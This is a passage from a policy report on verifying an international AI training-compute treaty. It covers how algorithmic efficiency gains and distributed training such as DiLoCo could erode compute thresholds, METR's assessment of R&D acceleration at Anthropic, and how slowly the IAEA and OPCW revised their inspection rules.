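The threefold average includes the transformer, so quiet years bring less than a threefold gain. The average is a poor guide to safety because a secretariat could watch the margin shrink slowly for several years, decide that it had time to spare and then lose most of the remaining margin at once. In a 2025 passage quoted in the forum post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes similarly uneven progress, saying that every frontier company regularly finds improvements, often worth about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. A single 10-fold improvement would use up a tenfold margin.

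Inspectors might not recognize a jump in efficiency when it happened. An innovation whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that developers may have to use a lot of computation before they see its value. The 2022 correction only required developers to change the balance between model size and the amount of training text, with no new chips or unusual equipment. Ho and colleagues calculate that this change cuts the computation needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models. A quick procedure for changing the threshold, like the one the EU has for its own, can't begin until somebody notices that the old one no longer works.

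### Computation outside pre-training

These estimates all largely leave out methods that improve a model after pre-training, which developers now rely on much more than they used to. One such method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reasoning models, which developers usually train this way, work through a problem at length before answering, so they use more computation for each answer.

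Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that moving from conventional to reasoning models improved capabilities about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. That equals the safety margin in the example. Two models with the same pre-training total can now have very different capabilities, so past experience with pre-training is a weaker guide for setting a threshold.

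A threshold can include reinforcement learning if it covers all training computation, as the MIRI draft's does. But reinforcement learning may be hard to count, because much of it consists of running the model to produce attempts, which looks a lot like ordinary inference. A developer could describe these attempts as normal use and declare only the updates to the model as training. Kimpson's power monitor, which is trained to recognize permitted inference, would have to distinguish it from these attempts.

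Computation at the time of use is a separate problem, because training thresholds don't count it. A developer could stay within the limit and make up for a weaker model by running it for longer on each question. But every answer needs the extra computation again, so a state with a few hidden chips could run such a model only slowly or in a small number of copies. Inspectors who keep track of chips could therefore still restrict its use to some extent, even if the training limit had stopped working.

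The forum post lists reinforcement learning among the changes that can't properly be expressed as gains in efficiency. If a model trained only to predict text could never gain some ability at any affordable scale, there is no original amount of computation to compare with, and g is undefined for that ability. Negotiators would need to test what models near the limit can do, because they couldn't work it out from a formula based on computation.

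### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

Outsiders usually estimate algorithmic progress from published models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on greater access. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation and the use of AI in research.

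Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4.

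Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the things it saw but could not describe. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage showing that METR also saw figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning and the training computation that went into each. Anthropic therefore has the sort of data that a secretariat would need to estimate g, but treats it as a commercial secret. A treaty would have to give inspectors access to such figures. Otherwise, inspectors would learn of a jump in algorithmic progress only when its results appeared in public.

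The index tracks how capable Anthropic's best models have become for any reason, including larger training runs, so the published result doesn't measure g, which is the fall in the computation needed for a fixed capability. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. That points toward better methods, but it doesn't give a value for g.

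Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, suggests how to convert a speedup in overall AI progress into a speedup in efficiency gains. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, treats capability as the product of training computation and efficiency. If overall progress doubles its pace while computation keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to account for the whole speedup, so it must be improving more than twice as fast as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If g was 3 before the speedup, it would now be between 3^2.5, or about 16, and 3^3, or 27. A tenfold margin would then last eight to ten months.

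Writing those figures into a treaty would be unwise, because they multiply an uncertain acceleration at one company by an uncertain historical rate. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which could make the later increase look larger. Cotra points out that each new gain takes more work to find, so the faster pace will last only if AI's help to researchers keeps growing. But METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Negotiators should at least consider what they would do if g were well above 3.

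### What an old limit can still do

A compute threshold can still be useful after T has passed, because frontier developers continue to improve their models by using enormous amounts of computation. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the performance gains in their data to larger training runs and 5–40% to algorithms. They also say their work gives no compelling evidence that developers could now train extremely small models to match much larger ones.

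A limit on training computation takes away the gains from scale even when efficiency keeps improving. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computation of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), an unrestricted developer's effective computation grows about 12-fold a year, while that of a developer held at a fixed limit grows threefold. After three years the restricted developer is behind by a factor of 4.1^3, or about 69. Its models are more capable than when the treaty began, and the limit no longer corresponds to the level of capability that negotiators had in mind, but its effective computation has doubled less than half as often as it would have without the limit. If g were 16, the limit would reduce the rate of doubling by only about a third.

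The limit might also reduce g. If the benefits of the most valuable innovations appear only in large runs, developers who can't do large runs will find fewer of these innovations. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that restrictions on computation could substantially slow algorithmic progress for this reason. Counting on this would be a mistake, because the benefits of reinforcement learning and better data may not depend on large runs in the same way.

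How much an ageing threshold matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. Under Daley's agreement, which is meant only to give warning, a fixed threshold will still catch the best models as long as they come from the largest runs. Runs below the threshold will mostly produce models that match the frontier of some years earlier. States might even want to raise the threshold, because ordinary commercial runs would otherwise start to cross it and the secretariat would receive many declarations of little interest.

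Scher and colleagues wrote the MIRI draft to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. A tenfold margin lasts only two years at g = 3, so they also restrict research into better algorithms, which would reduce g.

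## Does training spread over many sites defeat rules written for large data centers?

A limit on training computation applies to a whole run, so inspectors have to find all the chips that took part in it. That is easiest when the chips are in one building, but developers can also train one model on chips at several sites, which is known as distributed training. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy discussions often confuse two different forms of it, one in which a single company links several large data centers and another, called decentralized training, in which many small owners pool their chips over the internet. Either could make a run harder to detect and shut down, but small scattered sites are a much bigger problem for inspectors than a few enormous ones.

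### One company, several campuses

Companies link data centers mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the research group Epoch AI considers a training run that draws 10 gigawatts, more than the largest American power plant can supply. It divides the run among 23 sites near gas plants with spare capacity, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fiber-optic cable. Each site processes its share of a batch of text. The sites then exchange results and all make the same change to their copies of the model. Processing a batch takes about 4.8 seconds and the exchange about 0.22 seconds, so the exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

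Nvidia has done this on a smaller scale, training a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centers about 1,000 km apart. The run kept over 96% of the speed a similar number of chips had reached in one building. Lockwood's *multicluster training* quotes Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, who thinks training across data centers is inevitable as runs grow.

Splitting a run this way doesn't hide it. The smallest site in Epoch AI's plan would draw 300 megawatts, and analysts can already spot 10-megawatt sites in satellite images. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about tracking overstated, because only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply a frontier run, even across several locations. Laying the fiber would also require large, visible construction.

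Inspectors would have to change their accounting, though, by adding up a developer's computation across all its sites. If a developer divides a run of 10^25 FLOP equally among 20 sites, each site's records show only 5 × 10^23. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting a bank deposit to stay below the amount that banks must report. Banks deal with that by looking at a customer's deposits together. Transformer suggests that cloud companies should share information about large customers, since each already knows who is renting its chips.

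### How low-communication training works

Small owners have no dedicated fiber. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over such connections in the ordinary way would take 5,000 years. The model has 671 billion parameters, and the sites would have to send and receive a correction to every parameter after each of some 235,000 batches. Each exchange would take about eight days.

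In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which gets around this by exchanging corrections much less often. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others.
3. It then works out how far each parameter has moved since the start of the round.
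4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. They use the average to update the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

If θ is the shared model at the start of a round, and θ_m is site m's copy after H steps, the average difference over M sites is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m).

DiLoCo treats Δ as an estimate of the direction in which the model should move, and adds some of the movement from earlier rounds. This produces noticeably better models than subtracting Δ from θ, which would give the average of the M copies. In experiments, the copies could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

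Compression reduces the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run over the internet in which each site sent only the 64 largest values in every block of 4,096. Each value sent took 14 bits (2 for the value and 12 for its position) instead of the usual 32, which made an update 64 × 32/14, or about 146 times, smaller. Each site saved what it had left out and added it to later updates. For the model's 72 billion parameters, an update shrank from about 288 gigabytes to 2, and the sites exchanged one only every 30 steps.

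Copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and merging them wastes some of the work. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase reduces it by the same factor, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data center to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tested that extrapolation at close to 10,000 sites. But if it is roughly right, a compute threshold is stricter for scattered training than for a data center, because the wasted operations count toward the limit.

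### What Decoupled DiLoCo added

In the original DiLoCo, all the sites have to finish a round before any of them can start the next, so a slow or broken site holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind, April 2026) removes this requirement. A central program collects updates and waits only until a minimum number of sites have sent theirs, plus a short grace period if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more text. A site that drops out receives the current model when it returns and continues from there.

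In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a chip failed about every 13 seconds. A conventional run that could drop failed chips and continue spent 40% of its time on useful work. Dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86%.

Google DeepMind also used the method for real training, on a much smaller scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests with Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training. The team could also mix different generations of Google's chips in one run without reducing the model's quality.

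If training is spread over many sites, inspectors would have to keep old chips in their inventories for longer, because those chips can still contribute to a new model. Cutting the power at one site would no longer stall a run, since the other sites would continue. A rule based on connection speed also becomes less useful when 2 to 5 gigabits per second is enough to link the sites. But Google's data centers are large, and any rule based on a site's capacity would cover them regardless of how they communicate.

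### How far behind are internet runs?

Epoch AI reviewed decentralized training in December 2025 and found that the computation used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold a year for frontier runs. The largest internet runs still used roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up around 2031.

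Epoch AI thinks decentralized training runs are unlikely to catch up with frontier runs this decade. It is optimistic about bandwidth, because developers have several ways to reduce traffic that they haven't yet combined, but it doubts whether decentralized projects can gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, folding@home, simulated proteins on people's home computers. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, a small fraction of the number used to train Grok 4. Bitcoin is a more generous comparison, because its miners own about $30 billion of equipment, enough money to buy a data center capable of a frontier run. From these two cases Epoch AI estimates that today's decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, which would sustain the present growth rate for another three to six years.

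Two larger models have appeared since. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026, was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) and used more computation than any earlier training run over the internet. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on several other tests. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, describes it as matching LLaMA 2, a 2023 model. Lidin and colleagues also had trouble recruiting enough chips, and had to extend their training schedule because fewer participants joined than planned.

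The other is Orion-100B, which its developer calls the largest model yet trained over the open internet. The training run split the model between machines instead of giving each machine a full copy. But Cruz presents the run in *Orion-100B* as a test of whether the system works, and the team stopped it after two days and only 1.1 billion tokens.

Six operations per parameter per token gives the totals for the internet runs:

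| Model | Where it was trained | Training computation (FLOP) | Compared with the MIRI draft's 10^24 ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 6% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48% |
| Orion-100B | Internet | 6.6 × 10^20 | Less than 0.1% |
| Grok 4 | Data center | About 5 × 10^26 | 500 times |

Whether a 1,000-fold gap is reassuring depends on the agreement. If its purpose is to warn each side about the other's best models, inspectors can ignore internet runs for several years. But internet runs could break a ban with a fixed limit while still far behind the frontier. Covenant-72B used almost half the compute at which the MIRI draft's ban starts. If the largest internet runs grew 20-fold a year, they would pass that limit about three months after Covenant-72B.

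Epoch AI's forecast is also about volunteers and small companies. A government breaking a treaty could use its own chips instead of recruiting anyone, but it would have to keep them secret. So the slow growth of open networks is weak evidence of what a determined state could do. But open networks are also poor models for a secret one. The Covenant-72B project recruited strangers and coordinated them on a public blockchain, and each participant was supposed to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Eight B200s are about 20 H100-equivalents, so the MIRI draft would have required every participant to register.

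*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more pessimistic than Epoch AI. It warns that frontier training could become physically hard to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. That continued scaling is far from certain, but reinforcement learning makes it more plausible. The machines that generate attempts at a task can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they need much less contact with each other than machines doing pre-training. The INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 machines this way, with four times as much computing power generating attempts as updating the model. Heim and Pilz's reassuring argument relies partly on the need for large sites and new fiber, and Transformer acknowledges that a shift to reinforcement learning could remove that need.

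### A definition revised after five months

MIRI has already had to revise its draft because of distributed training. In the November 2025 version, Scher and colleagues set the threshold for a covered chip cluster at 16 H100-equivalents of processing capacity. Chips in different places counted together if they had a fast enough connection or worked on the same task. MIRI set the cut-off for a fast enough connection at 25 gigabits per second because that is slower than the links inside AI data centers but faster than almost any connection to a home or ordinary office. In the notes to the draft, MIRI acknowledged that memory is important in training but said it mattered less than operations per second.

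On April 9, 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a second definition, after a study of distributed training found a gap in the first. The new definition keeps the capacity limit and the rules about connections, and adds a limit on accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. A group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of this memory, the amount in 16 H100s, must now be registered even if its processing capacity is below the limit.

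Memory matters more in this kind of training because DiLoCo-style methods normally require every site to hold a whole copy of the model. A memory limit is also easier to enforce than the rule about working on the same task, which requires evidence connecting one site to others. Anyone who can count the chips at a single site can add up their memory. The disadvantage is that some owners with slow chips and a lot of memory will have to register even though they don't intend to train anything large.

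The two versions are about five months apart, which is fast compared with the American export rules. But a single organization was editing its own proposal, with no government to persuade or inspectors to retrain. If the treaty had been in force, the director-general might have been able to adopt the new definition immediately, but states would still have had to find the newly covered clusters. If that took the full 120 days the draft initially allows, the total would be about nine months, even without political delay.

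The five months also leave out the time it took to recognize the problem. DiLoCo was public in 2023, two years before the first draft, and MIRI says it had long been aware that somebody might use distributed training to evade the agreement. Counting from 2023, the revision took more than two years. The method already existed when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, so technology didn't really overtake a sound definition. If they had studied the method more closely then, they might have included the memory limit in the first draft.

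### What would still expose a secret network

MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a large training network hidden under the revised draft. States would first locate and track most existing AI chips, leaving few for a violator to use. The network would need technicians to maintain its many sites, and the draft protects and rewards people who report illegal operations. The United States and China could also demand inspections of suspicious or randomly chosen sites, and evidence found at one site might lead inspectors to the others. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) adds forensic accounting as another way to detect the network, because someone has to pay for the equipment.

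These are sensible reasons, and most of them don't depend on the details of a training method. For example, improving DiLoCo wouldn't make technicians less likely to talk. But MIRI is judging its own proposal, and its estimate of how well scattered training would work comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, so the penalty for using thousands of sites could be larger or smaller than predicted. The memory limit could also need revising if methods that divide a model between sites, as Orion-100B does, prove practical for full training runs.

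The largest uncertainty is how many chips inspectors would fail to find at the start. MIRI's confidence depends on states being able to find a very large share of all chips, including the many with no known owner, before a violator uses them.

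## How long have nuclear and chemical inspectorates taken to change their methods?

MIRI could revise its definition of a covered chip cluster in five months because it didn't need anybody's consent. The IAEA and the OPCW need the consent of governments, including some that would prefer weaker inspections. Each has made a major revision after discovering an important gap in its rules. The IAEA discovered its gap when inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons program in Iraq in 1991, and the OPCW when someone tried to murder a former Russian spy in England in 2018. The OPCW's revision took about three years from the first sign of failure to use in the field. The IAEA's took about five years for some measures and between six and a half and more than twenty years for others, depending on the country.

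### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliged it to declare all its nuclear material and accept IAEA inspections. Under the standard inspection agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, a state reported how much uranium and plutonium each plant held. Inspectors then visited agreed points in those plants to count fuel, take measurements and check seals and cameras. The agreement legally covered undeclared material too, but inspectors had few practical ways to look for it.

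After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access to Iraq. In mid-1991 they found that Iraq had spent nearly a decade trying to produce highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research center where the IAEA regularly checked declared reactor fuel, but its routine inspections didn't include the buildings where the work was done.

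The IAEA's methods failed in Iraq because their designers had mainly worried about states diverting material from declared plants, and Iraq built plants that it didn't declare. New technology didn't cause the failure. One of Iraq's enrichment methods used calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large magnets, and American engineers had used them in the 1940s to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It took a war to reveal the failure. Without the Security Council's order, the IAEA might have gone on reporting that Iraq's declared material was all in place.

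The IAEA's Board of Governors made two changes fairly quickly. In February 1992 it confirmed that the IAEA could demand special inspections at undeclared places, which existing agreements already allowed but inspectors had hardly used. It also asked states to provide design information on new plants much earlier.

The IAEA's power to demand special inspections soon proved weak. Samples from North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

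### Programme 93+2

The secretariat began a broader review, Programme 93+2, in 1993. It planned to finish in two years, in time for the 1995 conference at which NPT members would decide whether to extend the treaty. Staff sorted the possible measures into those that existing agreements allowed and those that needed new legal authority.

The most important measure in the first group was environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The isotopes in a particle can show that somebody enriched uranium further than the state declared, and it is very hard to clean every particle out of a building. The secretariat concluded that inspectors could already take such samples anywhere they had a right to be, visit some plants unannounced, and use cameras that transmit pictures to headquarters.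 The Board accepted these measures in June 1995, and inspectors began to collect baseline samples in 1996.

Environmental sampling took about five years to go from the discoveries in Iraq to regular use, even though no government had to ratify anything. The program began only after two of those years. Much of the remaining time went to trials in volunteer countries, setting up a new laboratory clean enough to handle the samples, and persuading the Board. An AI verification secretariat would have similar work to do even if it had full authority to change its instruments.

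The second group of measures became the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540). A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated it from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved it on May 15, 1997. Countries with large civilian nuclear industries had worried about the cost and commercial secrets, and wanted the nuclear-armed states to accept some of the same duties.

Under the protocol a state also reports on its uranium mines, on nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, on the manufacture of parts such as centrifuge rotors and on every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or in some cases two hours' if they are already at the site. This was a much bigger change than adding a new instrument, because it let inspectors visit places and ask questions that the old agreements did not cover.

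### Consent, one state at a time

The Board's approval created only a template. Each state then had to sign its own protocol and bring it into force, usually after a vote in its parliament.

| State | Protocol in force | Time since the Board approved the model |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | December 1997 | 7 months |
| Japan | December 1999 | 2 years 7 months |
| The 15 members of the EU at the time | April 2004 | 7 years |
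| Russia | October 2007 | 10 years 5 months |
| United States | January 2009 | 11 years 8 months |
| Iraq | October 2012 | 15 years 5 months |

Ratification doesn't have to take a decade, since Australia also had to ratify and took less time than that. The EU's non-nuclear states shared a single protocol, which could not take effect until each of them had finished its own procedure, so they all had to wait for the slowest. In the United States, the Senate approved the protocol in 2004, Congress passed the law to carry it out in 2006, and the protocol took effect in 2009. Foreign opposition and technical problems caused little of that five-year delay. The delay did little direct harm to inspections, since the United States already had nuclear weapons and could exclude sites for reasons of national security, but it was awkward for a government that was asking others to hurry.

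By 2024, 27 years after the IAEA's Board approved the model Additional Protocol, about 140 states had a protocol in force, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt did not. Iran signed its protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily without ratifying it. It stopped in early 2006, resumed in 2016 under its nuclear deal with six world powers, and stopped again in 2021.

The states that held out included some that inspectors most wanted to examine. A revision that binds only the states that accept it can be in force in most of the world and still not cover the country that prompted it. In an agreement between two states, each government would have only one other to persuade, but that government could hold up every revision.

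### A four-month route

The Additional Protocol has a much quicker procedure for amending its technical annexes. One annex lists 15 activities that states must report, such as making centrifuge parts, and the other lists equipment and materials whose export they must report. Article 16 allows the Board to amend either list on the advice of a group of experts. Amendments take effect four months later, without states having to ratify them.

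As far as the public record shows, the Board has never used this power. The annexes have not changed since 1997, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries whose control list was the basis for the export annex, has revised its own list several times. This is probably because nobody has wanted changes enough to start the procedure, rather than because the procedure is slow, since four months is short for a treaty. The Board prefers to decide by consensus, a longer list would mean more paperwork for companies, and no scandal like Iraq's has depended on an item missing from the annexes.

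Negotiators could copy Article 16 into an AI agreement and still find, decades later, that the list of covered chips had never changed. To avoid this, they would need to assign someone to propose changes or set dates by which the Board must review the list.

### Two disputes over discretion

In February 1992, within a year of the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA Board adopted a rule that states should provide design information about new nuclear plants earlier. The old rule, Code 3.1, required a state to describe a new plant no later than about 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, by which time the building could be nearly complete. Modified Code 3.1 requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. The rule is part of a technical supplement to each state's agreement, so each state had to accept it by an exchange of letters. Iran did so only in February 2003, eleven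 years after the Board's decision, after an opposition group had exposed its undeclared construction at Natanz and Arak.

In March 2007 Iran announced that it would return to the old rule. The IAEA replied that a state could not change an agreed supplement on its own. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building an enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. The IAEA held that Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build it. Iran argued that it had reported the plant early, because no nuclear material had arrived there. The IAEA's Board criticized Iran that November, but no court or arbitrator settled which rule was in force.

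The other dispute concerned how the secretariat plans its inspections. For years it had used the same checklist for every plant of a given type. Under the State-Level Concept, which it developed in the 2000s, it looks at a country as a whole, works out how that country could obtain material for a weapon, and puts most of its effort into the most likely routes. Two countries with the same kind of reactor can therefore get different inspections. By 2012 the secretariat was already working this way in about 50 countries.

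Russia and a group of other states, including Iran, objected that year. They thought the secretariat had given itself too much discretion, and that it might treat countries differently for political reasons or rely on intelligence from their rivals. The secretariat sent the Board an explanation in 2013, but it did not satisfy them. After a series of meetings with member states, the secretariat sent a much longer explanation in August 2014. There it stated that the concept created no new rights or duties, and listed the six factors it would use to distinguish between countries. All were technical or legal, such as a country's nuclear facilities and the type of agreement it had signed. The secretariat also promised to check any information from other governments before relying on it. The Board took note in September 2014.

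The secretariat kept using the concept despite the objections, but it had to spend two years explaining it and lost some freedom to choose its criteria. Still, the secretariat had not asked states to take on new duties and had not needed a new instrument. An AI inspectorate that changed how it picked data centers to visit could expect the same complaint, and the complaint would be stronger if there were only two members and one thought the new method singled it out.

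### The OPCW's simplified procedure

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the treaty names it. Its lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine only which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors must monitor. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, and it has the strictest rules.

To amend the main text of the convention, states have to hold a special conference at which a single vote against is enough to defeat the change, and then ratify the result. Article XV provides a simpler route for the schedules and for other technical matters in the annexes:

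1. A member state sends its proposal to the director-general, who passes it on to all the others.
2. The director-general has 60 days from receiving the proposal to evaluate its consequences.
3. The executive council has 90 days, also from receipt, to recommend that states adopt or reject the proposal.
4. States then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes final.
5. If any state objects, the Conference of the States Parties, at which all members meet, decides at its next session.
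6. The director-general notifies states of an approved change, which takes effect 180 days later unless they have chosen a different period.

The change then binds every member. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms that states do not have to ratify or formally accept it. If no state objects and each step takes all the time allowed, the process takes about 360 days. A single state can delay a change by objecting but can't veto it, because the Conference can decide by a two-thirds majority when it fails to reach consensus.

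States had used the Article XV procedure twice before 2018, both times to relax a rule, and nobody had tried to use it to add a chemical. In 1999 they dropped the advance notice for tiny medical shipments of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1. The second change took effect on January 31, 2005, and allowed countries that joined late to convert old weapons plants to peaceful use. Libya, which needed this change, had joined less than a year earlier. So Article XV can work about as fast as it was designed to when a change helps someone and harms no one.

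### The Novichok listing

Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but left them out of the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) because they feared exposing their sources and teaching others about a new kind of weapon. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet chemist, later published the agents' chemical structures in a book. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, by Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, reports that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked into the subject in 2011 and found nothing to confirm such claims.

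On March 4, 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury. Britain accused Russia, which denied it. In June a woman in nearby Amesbury sprayed herself with the same agent from a discarded perfume bottle and later died.

The OPCW's laboratories identified the chemical by April 12, less than six weeks after the attack. That month, Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the schedules, Italy called for quick action, and Russia itself suggested that the director-general prepare a draft. Kelle observes that those asking the secretariat to act did not fully appreciate that a member state first had to make a formal proposal. In early July, the Scientific Advisory Board recommended that the OPCW consider a change. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal covering two large families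 of Novichoks on October 16, which was 226 days after the poisoning.

The next steps followed a set timetable. The director-general's evaluation took 59 days, and the council recommended adoption on January 14, 2019, the 90th day. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. It then objected on April 9, five days before the objection period ended.

By then Russia had a rival proposal with five groups of chemicals, two of which overlapped with the Western proposal. The third group was one more Novichok, and the fourth consisted of carbamates, a different type of nerve agent that the United States had researched during the Cold War. The council rejected the Russian proposal in February, largely because the secretariat had found that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi objected to that rejection on the same day that Russia objected to the Western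 proposal, so both proposals went to the Conference.

Russia suggested merging the two proposals. Costanzi and Koblentz recount that the three Western sponsors refused and insisted on separate decisions, and that Russia dropped its fifth group in September. On November 27 the Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. The CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a set of daily reports from the meeting, says the adoption took a few seconds and ended in applause. The next day the same states needed a vote to pass the OPCW's budget, which they did by 106 to 19, with Russia and China against. They disagreed mainly over funding for a team that would name the users of chemical weapons.

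The director-general sent the notification on December 10, and the changes took effect 180 days later, on June 7, 2020. That was 600 days after the proposal and 826 days after the poisoning. These were the first changes that states had ever made to the schedules.

### After the change took effect

A new list was of little use until governments had declared what they held and inspectors could check it. The convention sets no deadlines for declarations after a change to the schedules, so the secretariat had to derive them from other provisions. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gave countries until October 2, 2020, to declare any new site where they were already working with the new chemicals and meant to continue in 2021. An inspection would follow as soon as possible. Reports on activities during 2020 were due by March 31, 2021.

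Inspectors also needed reference data on the new chemicals to compare with their samples. Kelle lists council decisions of March 2021 and March 2022 that added this data to the OPCW's database of chemical measurements. The first came just over three years after the Salisbury attack. The OPCW's validation experts had met in September 2020, so even this technical step took almost six months to get council approval.

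The delay may also have helped Russia avoid declaring a chemical weapons site. In April 2018 it announced plans to demolish the chemical weapons center at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks originated. Russia had just finished destroying its declared stockpile and gave that as the reason. But Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if the building was gone by June 2020, Russia would not have to declare it under the new rules. An AI developer could use a long notice period similarly, by finishing a training run or breaking up a cluster before a new definition applied.

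In August 2020, less than three months after the new list took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that, according to Kelle, combined features of several newly listed chemicals but fell outside every entry. Using it was still illegal, because the convention's general ban applies to any poison. But a laboratory that made it would not have had to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended that states close other gaps, including a family of Novichoks that neither proposal covered.

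### Canada's two dates

Canada, which had sponsored the Western proposal, was bound by the changes from June 7, 2020, the same day as everyone else. The Government of Canada's *Canada EC 94 National Statement* (2020), delivered to the OPCW's council that July, gives this date. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) lists the changes as coming into force for Canada eight months later, on February 5, 2021. The gap does not reflect slow ratification, because the treaty did not require Canada to ratify the changes.

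Canadian law also covered the new chemicals from that day, June 7, so Canadians needed a license to handle them even though the list printed in the law did not mention them. In the Standing Senate Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Trade's *Evidence* (2020), Dan Costello, a senior official in the foreign ministry, explained that the law carrying out the convention included a copy of the original schedules but provided that the convention would prevail if the two disagreed. The treaty series does not include a reason for the February date. It most likely records the end of Canada's own paperwork, which had begun when the government put the changes before Parliament in March 2020.

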